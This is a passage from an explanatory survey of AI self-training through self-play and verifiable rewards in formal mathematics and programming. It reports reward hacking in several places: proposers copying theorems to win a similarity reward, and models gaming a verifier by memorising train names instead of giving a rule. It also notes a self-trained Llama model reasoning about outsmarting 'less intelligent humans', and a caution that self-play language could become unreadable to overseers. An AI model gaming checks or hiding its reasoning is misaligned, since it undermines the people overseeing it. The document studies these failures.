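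In the main experiment, all three roles began as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion adjustable numbers that had already been trained extensively in Lean. The target was a fixed list of 3,323 problems, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics. As a baseline, Bailey and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning on the same list, with the best of three methods they had tested. They fitted curves to the results to estimate where each system would level off.

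Self-play with guidance levelled off at an estimated 67.1% of problems solved, 7% higher than the baseline. Without the guide, the estimate was 65.5%. Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences under 1.1%, so the guide's own contribution looks real but small. The link to unsolved problems probably mattered more. When the researchers removed both the guide and that link, the proposer still wrote plenty of difficult problems, but the solver did no better than the baseline.

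They also tried a proposer that never learned, like the Gemini model AlphaProof uses to write variants. This beat the baseline but did worse than a trained proposer, even one without a guide, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem a fixed proposer could write. The solver's training method also mattered. With CISPO, which compares attempts within a group as GRPO does, the solver's attempts became nearly identical, so it either always succeeded on a problem or always failed. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped improving.

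After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had solved more of the problems on the list than a version almost a hundred times larger. The comparison favours the small model, because the larger one had only four attempts per problem, about 13,000 in all. The scores also include problems the system practised on, so they show that self-play can solve more of a fixed list, but not that the solver became better at mathematics in general.

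### Checking work without Lean

Most mathematics exists only in ordinary language. A proposer that writes in ordinary language and earns a reward whenever the solver fails can easily cheat by writing problems that make no sense. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (Lai, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the proposer supply an answer with each problem. If a verifier accepts the problem and answer, the proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate. Otherwise it earns nothing.

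Integrals suit this method because they are much easier to check than to solve. The proposer can start from x² sin x and differentiate it to get 2x sin x + x² cos x. The solver receives only the derivative and has to recover the original function. SymPy, a standard algebra program, checks the pair by differentiating the answer.

Lai and colleagues started from a small language model that solved 28.8% of competition-level integrals on the first attempt. Three rounds of their method raised this to 51.0%. Ordinary reinforcement learning without invented problems reached 38.8%, and R-Zero, a self-play system that takes the solver's most common answer as correct, reached 30.5%. For general mathematics they had no exact check, so a language model judged whether each problem and answer were valid. The average score across a range of tests still rose from 56.8% to 69.0%, which suggests an imperfect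 verifier can be good enough for problems with short answers.

Judging a whole proof is harder, since a proof can reach the right conclusion through a false step. The Chinese company DeepSeek addressed this problem with DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025. Experts scored sample proofs as complete, slightly flawed or wrong, and DeepSeek trained a grader to match their scores. A grader can give the right score while listing errors that aren't there, so a language model also checked whether the listed errors were real. DeepSeek then trained a prover to write proofs that the grader scored highly. The prover also had to assess its own proof, and it received a higher reward for correctly reporting a flaw than for claiming that a flawed proof was complete.

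As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so the grader has to improve too. DeepSeek ran the grader many times on each difficult new proof and checked every error it reported. If several runs found a real error, the proof got a low score, and if none did, it got full marks. DeepSeek trained the next grader on these scores, which entirely replaced the experts' scores in the last rounds. The method works because many runs together catch errors that one run would miss, and confirming an error is easier than finding it.

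DeepSeek reported that its system, writing proofs in ordinary language, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest, where the best human score was 90. But repeated grading can't catch a mistake that every grading run misses, and training could teach the prover to make such mistakes. Lean's kernel doesn't have this weakness, although Lean needs a formal statement of the theorem first.

### How far systems have got without human mathematics

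Minimo comes closest to training itself in the strict sense. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) started it with a network with random weights and the axioms of one subject at a time (propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory). Its training used no human theorems, proofs or text.

A random network would normally produce gibberish, so Minimo limits each symbol to those that can still lead to a well-formed statement. It uses Peano for the proofs, a small formal system that lists every permitted step, like the legal moves in a board game. The same network proposes the statements and guides a tree search for their proofs.

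Minimo measures a theorem's difficulty by how improbable its proof is under the current network. It labels the hardest 10% of proved statements "hard", the easiest 50% "trivial" and the rest "easy". The proposer learns to write statements that fit each label, and Minimo then prompts it for hard ones. These labels replace a reward, and the standard for "hard" rises as the solver improves.

At first, Minimo could prove only 10–20% of the conjectures. Poesia and colleagues therefore had it save whatever a failed search had proved along the way. An attempt to prove 2 + 1 = 0 can't succeed, but it may derive 2 + 1 = 3, which Minimo saves as a theorem with its proof. A single search can yield hundreds of new theorems this way. When the researchers switched this feature off for comparison, the proposer ended up producing easy statements in all three subjects.

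Over five rounds of training, the longest proof that Minimo found for its own conjectures grew from 4 steps to 9 in group theory, from 5 to 11 in logic and from 4 to 7 in arithmetic. It also got better at proving human-written theorems from a logic textbook and a game that teaches beginners to use Lean. Only the final version could prove by induction that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1. This is progress for a system that started out random, but the theorem is an exercise for beginners.

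The following table lists the systems in order, from those that train themselves in the loose sense to those that do so in the strict sense. Poesia and colleagues describe TacticZero as an earlier attempt to learn to prove theorems through reinforcement learning alone. It falls between the two senses because people chose its problems.

| System | What it learned from people first | Source of practice problems | Verifier |
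|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Human text and experts' scores | People | Language model |
| Lai and colleagues' system | Human text | Variations on human problems | SymPy or a language model |
| AlphaProof | Human text and Mathlib proofs | Translations and variants of human problems | Lean |
| STP and self-guided self-play | Human text | Human problems and invented ones | Lean |
| TacticZero | No human proofs | People | Proof checker |
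| Minimo | Axioms only | Its own conjectures | Peano |

AlphaGeometry, the predecessor of the system that solved the Olympiad's geometry problem, only partly fits this order. According to Poesia and colleagues, it learned entirely from hundreds of millions of artificial problems, with no human examples, and was very good at Olympiad geometry. But the solutions it learned from came from a specialised geometry solver written by people rather than from its own attempts, and nobody has an equivalent solver for mathematics as a whole.

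Minimo's main limitation is that it can't use theorems it has already proved. It has to start every proof from the axioms, which may make the proof exponentially longer. So it often made its conjectures harder by making them more complicated. One of its late theorems in group theory is that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))), where e is the identity element. Multiplying by e changes nothing, so this reduces to e = e, which was one of its first conjectures.

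The experiment was also very small. Minimo made 200 conjectures in each of its five rounds, or 1,000 per subject, compared with AlphaProof's 80 million statements. Its results are therefore weak evidence of what a strict system could do with AlphaProof's computing budget, but more computing alone wouldn't give such a system a library of theorems to build on.

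## How do AI systems train themselves to program?

Minimo had to start every proof from the axioms, but a program can use libraries that people have written, and any computer can test the program by running it. Reinforcement learning for programming therefore mainly needs problems that come with tests. Programming contests supply many such problems, and OpenAI used contests to compare training with strategies designed by hand.

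### From hand-designed strategies to training

In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI (2025) tested two of its systems on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Contestants had ten hours for six problems and could submit up to 50 programs for each. The first, o1-ioi, was a language model with extra reinforcement learning on programming problems and a hand-designed strategy for choosing which programs to submit. It wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, ran them on 256 test inputs it had generated, and grouped programs that gave identical outputs. It then ranked the groups using a learned score and penalties for failed tests, and submitted programs from the highest-ranked groups.

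Its successor, o3, was trained with much more reinforcement learning and used no such strategy. OpenAI simply had it write 1,024 programs for each problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computing to produce.

| System | Choice of programs | Submissions per problem | Points out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | Random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | Hand-designed strategy | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection | 10,000 | 362 |
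| o3 | Most computing used | 50 | 396 |

With 10,000 submissions, o1-ioi scored above the gold-medal threshold of about 360 points, so it had often written a good program but failed to pick it out. o3 had learned to check its own work. When checking was difficult, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' outputs on small inputs. This check emerged in training, without OpenAI's engineers designing it, and served some of the same purpose as o1-ioi's grouping and ranking.

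Codeforces, a contest website, rates programmers on a scale like the one used in chess. On OpenAI's simulated Codeforces contests, o1-ioi reached 1,807 without its contest strategy and 2,214 with it, while o3 reached 2,724. General training did better than a strategy built for contests, but this wasn't a controlled experiment. o3 had newer training data, and OpenAI ran it on the Olympiad problems only after the event. Hand-designed selection remained useful. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used grouping and ranking to reach a gold-medal score on the 2025 Olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download.

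### Inventing tasks by running code

The Absolute Zero Reasoner, which Zhao and colleagues built in 2025, writes its own problems instead of using contest problems written by people. One language model both proposes and solves the tasks, and each task starts from a program, an input and the program's output for that input. For example, the `largest_gap` function from the first section, with the input [1, 9, 4] and the output 5, could supply three kinds of task.

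| Task | What the solver gets | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | The function and [1, 9, 4] | 5 |
| Find an input | The function and 5 | Any list with a largest gap of 5, such as [0, 5] |
| Write the program | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | A program that also gives the right outputs for hidden inputs |

The hidden inputs are there to catch programs that merely memorise the examples.

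In each round, the proposer reads several of its earlier tasks and writes a new program and input that differ from them. Python runs the program twice. The task is valid if the program finishes without an error, gives the same output both times and uses no packages from a list of risky ones. The output serves as the answer key, so nobody has to write one. For program-writing tasks, the proposer takes a program from an earlier task and adds new inputs and a description. The solver attempts the tasks, Python checks its answers, and training updates the model in both roles. Zhao and colleagues supplied one starting example, a function that returns its input unchanged, and they note that the model could have started without it.

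The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

For success rates of 0, 1/8, 1/2 and 1, the rewards are 0, 0.875, 0.5 and 0. The proposer earns most when the solver succeeds only rarely, but if it aims for very rare successes, all the attempts may fail and it earns nothing. Suppose the solver makes eight attempts and each succeeds with probability p. The proposer's expected reward is then

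(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

which is highest at p ≈ 0.26. Its best target is a task that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

### What Absolute Zero gained

Zhao and colleagues tested the models on standard coding and mathematics problems that were not part of the self-play. The overall score is the average of the coding score and the mathematics score.

| Starting model | Overall before | Overall after | Gain in coding | Gain in mathematics |
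|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 3.6 | 22.8 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Larger Qwen models gained more overall (5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points), but only because they gained more in mathematics. Gains in coding, the subject the models practised, were about the same at every size. Zhao and colleagues take the overall trend as a sign that the method will benefit from scale.

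The 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.4, which also beat the best comparable system trained on human-written problems. That system scored 48.6 after practising on 57,000 mathematics problems, but it started from the plain Qwen model instead of the coding version. When Absolute Zero also started from the plain model, it scored 46.8. Training on invented tasks therefore worked nearly as well here as training on a large collection of human-written problems, but the evidence that it works better is weak.

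"Zero data" in this work means only "no new task data", since the starting models had already learned from human text and code.

Zhao and colleagues also saw worrying reasoning from the Llama model after self-play. In one case it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need oversight. The example doesn't show that the model would act on such an aim, or that self-play caused the remark, since the original Llama model might have written something similar. But a reward that depends only on the final answer doesn't discourage such reasoning.

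### Breaking and repairing real software

Training on short Python functions teaches a model little about how large programs fit together. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that a person who only ever used a Python interpreter could master Python without learning what real software contains. They therefore train a language model on real repositories, the collections of files that make up a piece of software. One copy of the model inserts a bug, and another copy repairs it.

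In the `largest_gap` example, the bug-inserting agent could delete the line that sorts the list, so that the function returns 8 for [1, 9, 4] instead of 5. It would then delete the test that reveals the mistake and leave one that still passes, such as a test on [1, 3, 8], which is already in order. The repairing agent gets the broken code and the deleted test, but no written description of the bug, and has to make every test pass.

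The real bugs are larger, and the bug-inserting agent has to submit each one as five files.

| File | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Test script | Runs the chosen tests |
| List of test files | Shows which files to restore before judging a repair |
| Parser | Turns the test output into a list of passes and failures |
| Bug patch | Makes the changes that break the software |
| Test-weakening patch | Removes or loosens tests that would reveal the bug |

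The system then runs several checks. The chosen tests must pass on the original software, enough of them must fail once the bug is in, and the weakened tests must hide some of those failures. Every file changed by the bug patch must also contribute to the failures, so the system restores one file at a time and checks whether at least one failing test now passes.

Other precautions prevent the repairing agent from cheating. The system deletes the repository's history so that the agent can't look up the original code there. Before judging the repair, it restores the original test files in case the agent has altered them. A failed repair can become a new bug for another attempt, which gives the agent practice at fixing the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

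An invalid bug earns the bug-inserting agent −1. For valid bugs, the reward is Absolute Zero's multiplied by 1.8, then lowered by 0.8. A success rate of 0 or 1 now earns −0.8, while 1/8 earns 0.775 and 1/2 earns 0.1. This rescaling doesn't change which target earns the most on average, so the best target is still about a quarter.

Wei and colleagues started from a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 harder ones. Both benchmarks describe each problem in ordinary language, which the self-play tasks never did.

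For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on the same repositories, with the same training settings, but gave it human-written problem descriptions and ready-made tests. The self-play model scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training. This is good evidence that a model can set itself useful software tasks, but much weaker evidence that the method can surpass the people who wrote the software. People wrote the repositories and most likely the tests that the agent selected from them, and the agent earns its reward by restoring behaviour that the original software already had.

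When Wei and colleagues simply asked the agent for bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the repairing agent learned less from them. The best results came from a mixture of deleting large pieces of code and undoing changes from the repository's history. A model that trained only on bugs saved from earlier runs also did worse than one that produced new bugs as it improved.

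### Replacing tests with a specification

All of these systems check programs on particular inputs, so a wrong program can earn a reward. This function is meant to sort a list of numbers:

```python
def sort(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))

assert sort([]) == []
assert sort([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]
```

It passes both tests, but `set` removes repeated numbers, so the function turns [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2].

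Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, replace tests with formal specifications. They use Verus, a tool that checks programs in the language Rust for every permitted input. A specification for sorting could look like this:

```rust
fn sort(xs: Vec<i32>) -> (ys: Vec<i32>)
    ensures
        forall|i: int, j: int| 0 <= i < j < ys.len() ==> ys[i] <= ys[j],
        ys@.to_multiset() == xs@.to_multiset(),
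```

The line beginning with `forall` requires the output to be in order. The last line requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Verus would reject a Rust version of the faulty function because [2, 2, 1] contains two 2s and [1, 2] contains only one. Without the last line, Verus would accept a function that always returns an empty list.

Verus can also reject a correct program if it can't prove it correct. The solver therefore has to add hints, such as a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats. Wilf and colleagues trained the solver only on programs that Verus accepted and did not penalise it for the rest, because some of those might have been correct.

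Training began with 274 specifications derived from human-written problems. The solver attempted each one ten times, and its success rate determined whether the specification was labeled easy, medium, hard or impossible. The proposer then read labeled examples and wrote new specifications at each level. The proposer was not trained, but the examples it read changed as the solver improved.

With a model of 3 billion adjustable numbers, this raised first-attempt success on the original 274 problems to 65.6%, compared with 34.5% when the model trained without invented problems. The system had practised on those 274 problems, so results on two other collections are a better test of general skill. Success rose from 11.0% to 25.3% on one collection and from 11.0% to 16.2% on the other.

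Two further experiments help explain the gains. When Wilf and colleagues trained on all the solver's programs, whether or not Verus accepted them, success on the original problems fell to 31.8%, which eliminated the benefit of inventing problems. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 invented problems, the success rate was 21.0% when the proposer wrote them all at once and 42.3% when it wrote them over five rounds with training in between.

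Yang later trained the proposer too, in a system called ANCORA. The proposer earns a reward only when exactly one of the solver's attempts succeeds, and a filter removes specifications that almost any program would satisfy. A model of the same size solved 81.5% of the original problems, and 36.2% and 17.2% of the other two collections. The first two results are large improvements, but each of the three comes from a single training run.

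### What the proposer should learn

Rewarding a proposer for difficulty makes little difference in programming. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, with the plain Qwen model, the overall score fell by 1.4 points. Wei and colleagues rewarded every valid bug equally, whatever the success rate, and the result was almost the same. They suspect that one noisy number, estimated from eight attempts, gives the proposer too little information about what makes a bug useful.

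They also argue that a perfect proposer would be harmful. Suppose it could write a test that passes at random a quarter of the time. The solver would then succeed at about the ideal rate whatever it did, so the proposer would earn close to its maximum reward and the solver would learn nothing. A fixed set of tests doesn't fully prevent this, because the proposer could put the random failure in the program and scramble the code until nobody could find it. In chess and Go, playing the game better is the skill the designers want, but a proposer can get better at its own game in ways that stop the solver from improving.

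Wei and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the proposer close to its instructions and to real, varied code. They also warn against relying on self-play to improve a model's use of ordinary language. If two copies of a model are trained only to communicate with each other, nothing in the training keeps their language understandable to people.

*CompassPlay* (2026) tries to reward usefulness directly. Two tasks can be equally difficult and still teach different things, so the method estimates whether practising on an invented task would also help with a fixed set of reference problems. It uses gradients. A gradient is a list with one entry for each adjustable number in the model, showing how a small change to that number would affect the model's error on a given solution. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the gradient for the invented task and the gradient for the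 reference problems:

r = (g_task · g_ref) / (‖g_task‖ ‖g_ref‖)

If a model had only two adjustable numbers and the reference gradient were (3, 4), a task with the gradient (6, 8) would score 1 because the two gradients point in the same direction. A task with the gradient (4, −3) would score 0 because its gradient is at a right angle to the reference, so a small training step on it would neither help nor hurt performance on the reference problems. As in Absolute Zero, tasks that the solver always or never gets right don't qualify.

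The main experiment used Absolute Zero's three task types and a Qwen coding model with 7 billion parameters. The reference set was 32 human-written mathematics problems with solutions, so this version used new human data, although the proposer never saw those problems.

| Proposer's reward | Coding score | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| No self-play | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| None, only the solver trained | 55.0 | 48.0 |
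| Difficulty, as in Absolute Zero | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Gradient alignment | 58.4 | 50.4 |

Most of the improvement came from training the solver. Rewarding difficulty added about two points in coding and nothing in mathematics, while gradient alignment did better in both. But gradient alignment's lead over the difficulty reward in mathematics was about as large as the variation in its scores between runs. Calculating the gradients also increased the computing needed for training by about a third. When the two methods used nearly equal computing, the lead shrank to about 1 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

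The researchers also tried gradient alignment in Lean, on the 3,323 problems that Bailey and colleagues had used. They had no outside reference set, so the proposer started from a theorem the solver had already proved, and that theorem's proof served as the reference. The proposer soon learned to match the reference by copying the theorem, often changing only the names. After 75 rounds, 96% of its eligible statements were near copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much a statement differed from the original reduced that share to below 0.5%. In one run of each method, the corrected version took 93 rounds to solve as many problems as the difficulty reward did in 150, but after 150 rounds it was only 21 problems ahead, at 2,031 to 2,010.

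## Does self-training add ability, and why does it stall?

Most of the gains described in the last two sections are higher scores on a single attempt. A model can raise that score by learning to solve problems it never solved before, or by more reliably solving problems it used to solve only occasionally. Researchers disagree about which of these RLVR mainly does. If it only improves reliability, self-training can't take a language model far beyond what it already learned from human text.

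### One attempt compared with many

Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. It equals the earlier formula for the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, averaged over all problems.

Suppose a base model (the model before RLVR) can solve 80% of the problems, each with probability 0.05 per attempt, and never solves the rest. After training, it can solve only 60% of them, but each with probability 0.9 per attempt.

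| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 54% |
| 8 | 27% | 60% |
| 28 | 61% | 60% |
| 64 | 77% | 60% |
| 256 | 80% | 60% |

The trained model is far better on one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 28 attempts. Which is more useful depends on whether anyone can check the answers. A mathematician using Lean could let the base model try 256 times and keep any proof that Lean's kernel accepts. Someone who needs a single answer and can't check it is better off with the trained model.

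Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with the same models after RLVR, on problems in mathematics, programming and interpreting images. The trained versions did better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematical problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one model that they tracked during training, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell.

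Training can lose solutions because a model's probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose a model tries algebra first on 95% of its attempts and geometry on 5%. Algebra works on most of the training problems, so RLVR raises its share to 99.99%. On a new problem that only geometry can solve, the chance of trying geometry at least once in 256 attempts falls from almost 100% to 2.5%. Researchers measure this narrowing with entropy,

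H = −Σ p log p

which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options. In this example it falls from 0.20 to 0.001.

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, does extend the range of problems the learning model can solve. Distillation can teach it methods from the stronger model, whereas RLVR can only reward what the model already produces.

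### Lucky guesses

A correct answer doesn't always come from correct reasoning. In the AIME, an American school contest that researchers often use as a benchmark, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses at a problem have about a 23% chance of including the right answer. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that RLVR makes correct reasoning more likely and lucky guesses less likely. If so, pass@k overstates the base model's reasoning ability.

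Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky guesses by reading the models' reasoning on school-level problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. The base model answered 25 of these problems, with sound reasoning in at least one attempt on 24 of them. The trained model also answered 25, with sound reasoning in at least one attempt on 23. The check was small, but base models also caught up in programming, where a lucky guess has almost no chance of passing every test. Guessing therefore probably explains only part of the base models' lead when models are allowed many attempts.

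RLVR also probably does not always improve reasoning. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to analyse chess positions and choose a move. When they rewarded only the final move, one model with 8 billion parameters improved from choosing the best move 21% of the time to 53%. But its estimates of each side's winning chances became less accurate, and it chose the move it had rated highest in only 72% of positions, down from 96%. When they also rewarded correct intermediate claims, the model chose the best move just as often and followed its own ratings in 98% of positions. They saw the same decline in reasoning on school mathematics when they rewarded only the answer.

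### Self-play under the same test

Yue and colleagues studied models that practised on problems written by people. Self-play might do better, because a proposer can keep adding new problems. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tested this on two coding models, of 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained with the Absolute Zero method. The models had up to 512 attempts at each programming problem and 2,048 at each AIME problem.

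Self-play improved results when the models had a few attempts at each problem. The base models were ahead with many attempts, but this time their lead was small enough to be chance. Chae and colleagues suggest that the proposer's changing supply of tasks helped preserve rare solutions. The proposer wrote harder problems as training went on, but the models' entropy still fell. These results are consistent with self-play losing less ability at many attempts than ordinary RLVR does, but they don't show that it adds any.

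Chae and colleagues also argue formally that self-play can't produce solutions to which the base model gives no probability. This is true but not very restrictive, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, however tiny. In practice, the limit is that training can't reward a solution until the model produces it.

### Problems that the base model never solves

One reply to Yue and colleagues is to train for longer. NVIDIA researchers did this in 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), and reported that their trained model solved some kinds of problem on which the starting model had failed at every attempt.

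A model that fails every attempt may still have a small chance of success. With a 1.2% chance per attempt, for example, it would fail 256 times in a row about 5% of the time. No test of this kind can therefore show that training created an ability from nothing. But even random typing would produce a correct solution given astronomically many attempts, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, and that wouldn't show an ability to do mathematics. The comparison is only informative at a feasible number of attempts, such as the 128 to 1,024 they had in mind. If training raises the chance of a proof from one in a million to one in two, it has added an ability for all practical purposes.

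Easier problems could make such a jump possible. Suppose a theorem requires two ideas, and on each attempt the model has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding each one. It will prove the theorem about once in a million attempts, which is too rare for training on the theorem itself to work. But if two easier problems each require only one of the ideas, the model will solve each problem about once in a thousand attempts. If practice on them raises the probability of finding each idea to 1/2, the model will prove the original theorem on a quarter of its attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

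Some of the evidence from Lean supports this. Bailey and colleagues' self-guided prover solved more of its target theorems than they could by repeatedly sampling proofs from the starting model. Their count includes every theorem solved at any point in the run, so the final model may no longer be able to solve some of them. For the last 300 theorems solved, a growing share of the invented practice problems was suitable for training as the system got closer to a proof. AlphaProof's gains over earlier versions of its own network provide similar evidence.

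Differences in setup could explain why these results disagree with those of Yue and colleagues. Both Lean systems had an exact verifier and made a very large number of attempts, and AlphaProof also had a huge supply of problems. It seems likely that RLVR on a small, fixed set of problems mostly improves reliability, and that long training on problems of gradually increasing difficulty can do more.

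### When the solver marks its own work

Self-play often stops improving long before it reaches such results. R-Zero, which treats the solver's most common answer as correct, shows one reason. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score by 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning, without a verifier or any problems written by people.

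R-Zero's proposer earns the most for problems on which the solver is undecided. If s is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the main part of the reward is

r = min(s, 1 − s)

which is highest at s = 0.5. Suppose the solver makes ten attempts at a problem and answers 30 five times, 24 four times and 12 once. The proposer gets the highest possible reward, and R-Zero takes 30 as the correct answer. If the correct answer is 24, training now makes the solver more likely to be wrong. The reward therefore favours problems on which a majority vote is unreliable.

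R-Zero's answer key became less accurate as the problems got harder. According to VentureBeat, 79% of the key's answers were correct in the first round and only 63% by the third, as judged by a stronger language model.

Wrong labels aren't always so harmful. Suppose a verifier accepts correct attempts with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. A model that is right with probability p earns an average reward of

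ap + b(1 − p) = b + (a − b)p

Suppose the average reward is a for a correct answer and b for a wrong one, and p is the share of the model's answers that are correct. As long as a is larger than b, raising p raises the model's average reward. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, for example, raising p from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the average reward from 0.41 to 0.62. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which training with up to 15% of labels wrong still achieved most of the benefit of a perfect verifier.

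But the formula assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. R-Zero's majority vote accepts the wrong answer that the model gives most often, so training reinforces the model's most common mistakes.

### The same problem in disguise

Proposers can also run out of ideas. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found that R-Zero typically stopped improving after three rounds, or even fell back towards the level of the base model. R-Zero's proposer loses reward when its questions resemble one another, but the program that compares them looks only at their wording and only within the current batch. It can miss that these two questions are the same:

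- A farm has chickens and rabbits with 10 heads and 28 legs. How many rabbits are there?
- A car park has motorcycles and cars, 10 vehicles with 28 wheels. How many cars are there?

Two differently worded questions can both reduce to x + y = 10 and 2x + 4y = 28, which give y = 4. Li, He and colleagues found that R-Zero's questions looked increasingly varied by its own measure, while the skills they required became more alike. The proposer also returned to kinds of question from earlier rounds.

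Their own system, R-Diverse, uses another language model to turn each question into a short program with neutral variable names. The two questions above would become almost identical programs. R-Diverse compares each new program with those from the same batch and all earlier rounds, and reduces the proposer's reward for close matches. The solver also practises on some old questions so that it doesn't forget how to answer them.

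| Average mathematics score | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| R-Diverse, 3 rounds | 50.7 | 55.4 |
| R-Diverse, 5 rounds | 52.6 | 56.5 |

R-Diverse was still improving after five rounds, so repetition was at least part of R-Zero's problem. But R-Diverse seems to have delayed the stall more than prevented it. The smaller model gained 8.1 points in the first three rounds and only 1.9 in the next two. When the average also includes tests of general reasoning, the last two rounds added 0.4 points.

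Something similar may happen even without a proposer's reward. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), long conversations between copies of a language model drift into the same few patterns whatever the starting topic.

### Filtering tasks and rewarding answers

Pu and colleagues tested whether self-play fails because of bad tasks or bad rewards. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Absolute Zero's output-prediction task, first with a similar filter, which admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. They then switched the filter off, so the solver could also train on programs with unreliable outputs, such as `print(list({"a", "b"}))`, which can print the two letters in either order.

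They also compared two rewards for the solver. One depended on whether its answer matched the program's real output. The other needed no answer key and was the share of the solver's attempts that gave the same answer, so an answer that appeared in 12 of 16 attempts received 12/16. They also repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language in which every valid program has exactly one output. The ranges below cover two versions of the proposer's reward.

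| Filter | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 14% | 53% |
| On | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Real output | Under 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | Under 1% | 18–38% |

The model improved under both rewards with the filter on, but without it the model became almost useless in Python under either. Under the agreement reward, all the attempts converged on the same wrong answers, and within about 200 training steps the reward was close to its maximum while accuracy was close to zero.

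Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. That holds for Python, but the results in the tiny language are less clear. Without a filter, the model there stayed near its starting level when its reward came from real outputs, and fell well below it only under the agreement reward. A filter is vital where tasks can be ambiguous. This failure shouldn't occur in Lean, because the kernel gives the same result every time it checks a proof.

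When the filter admitted 20% of the faulty programs, accuracy in Python stayed at 65%, but when it admitted 40%, accuracy fell to 0.4%. Even then, an average that included easier tests was slightly above its starting level, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have missed the collapse.

Even the runs with a strict filter stalled. The model improved quickly for the first 160 steps, while the proposer supplied new problems, and more slowly until step 440, while it practised on old ones. It then stopped improving. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks were both valid and of suitable difficulty. Relaxing the filter didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks, which would make the system less self-sufficient.

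### Passing the verifier without doing the task

A system with valid tasks and a reliable program to check its answers can still learn the wrong thing. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier checked only whether the rule gave the right direction for each train in the example, so a model could pass by listing which trains went east.

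To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and applied the same rule again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. They gave each model 1,000 tasks and counted the answers that passed the first check but not the second.

GPT-5 took this shortcut 4 times, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano took it 368 times. GPT-5 mini never took it at its lowest reasoning effort, but took it 32 times at medium effort and more than 80 times at high effort. Across all the models, 458 of the shortcuts came in the harder half of the tasks and 40 in the easier half.

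The models without RLVR never took the shortcut, but this comparison is weaker than it sounds. Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI had trained its models. Two open OLMo-3 models that had certainly gone through RLVR also took no shortcuts, although a version with more RLVR took 13.

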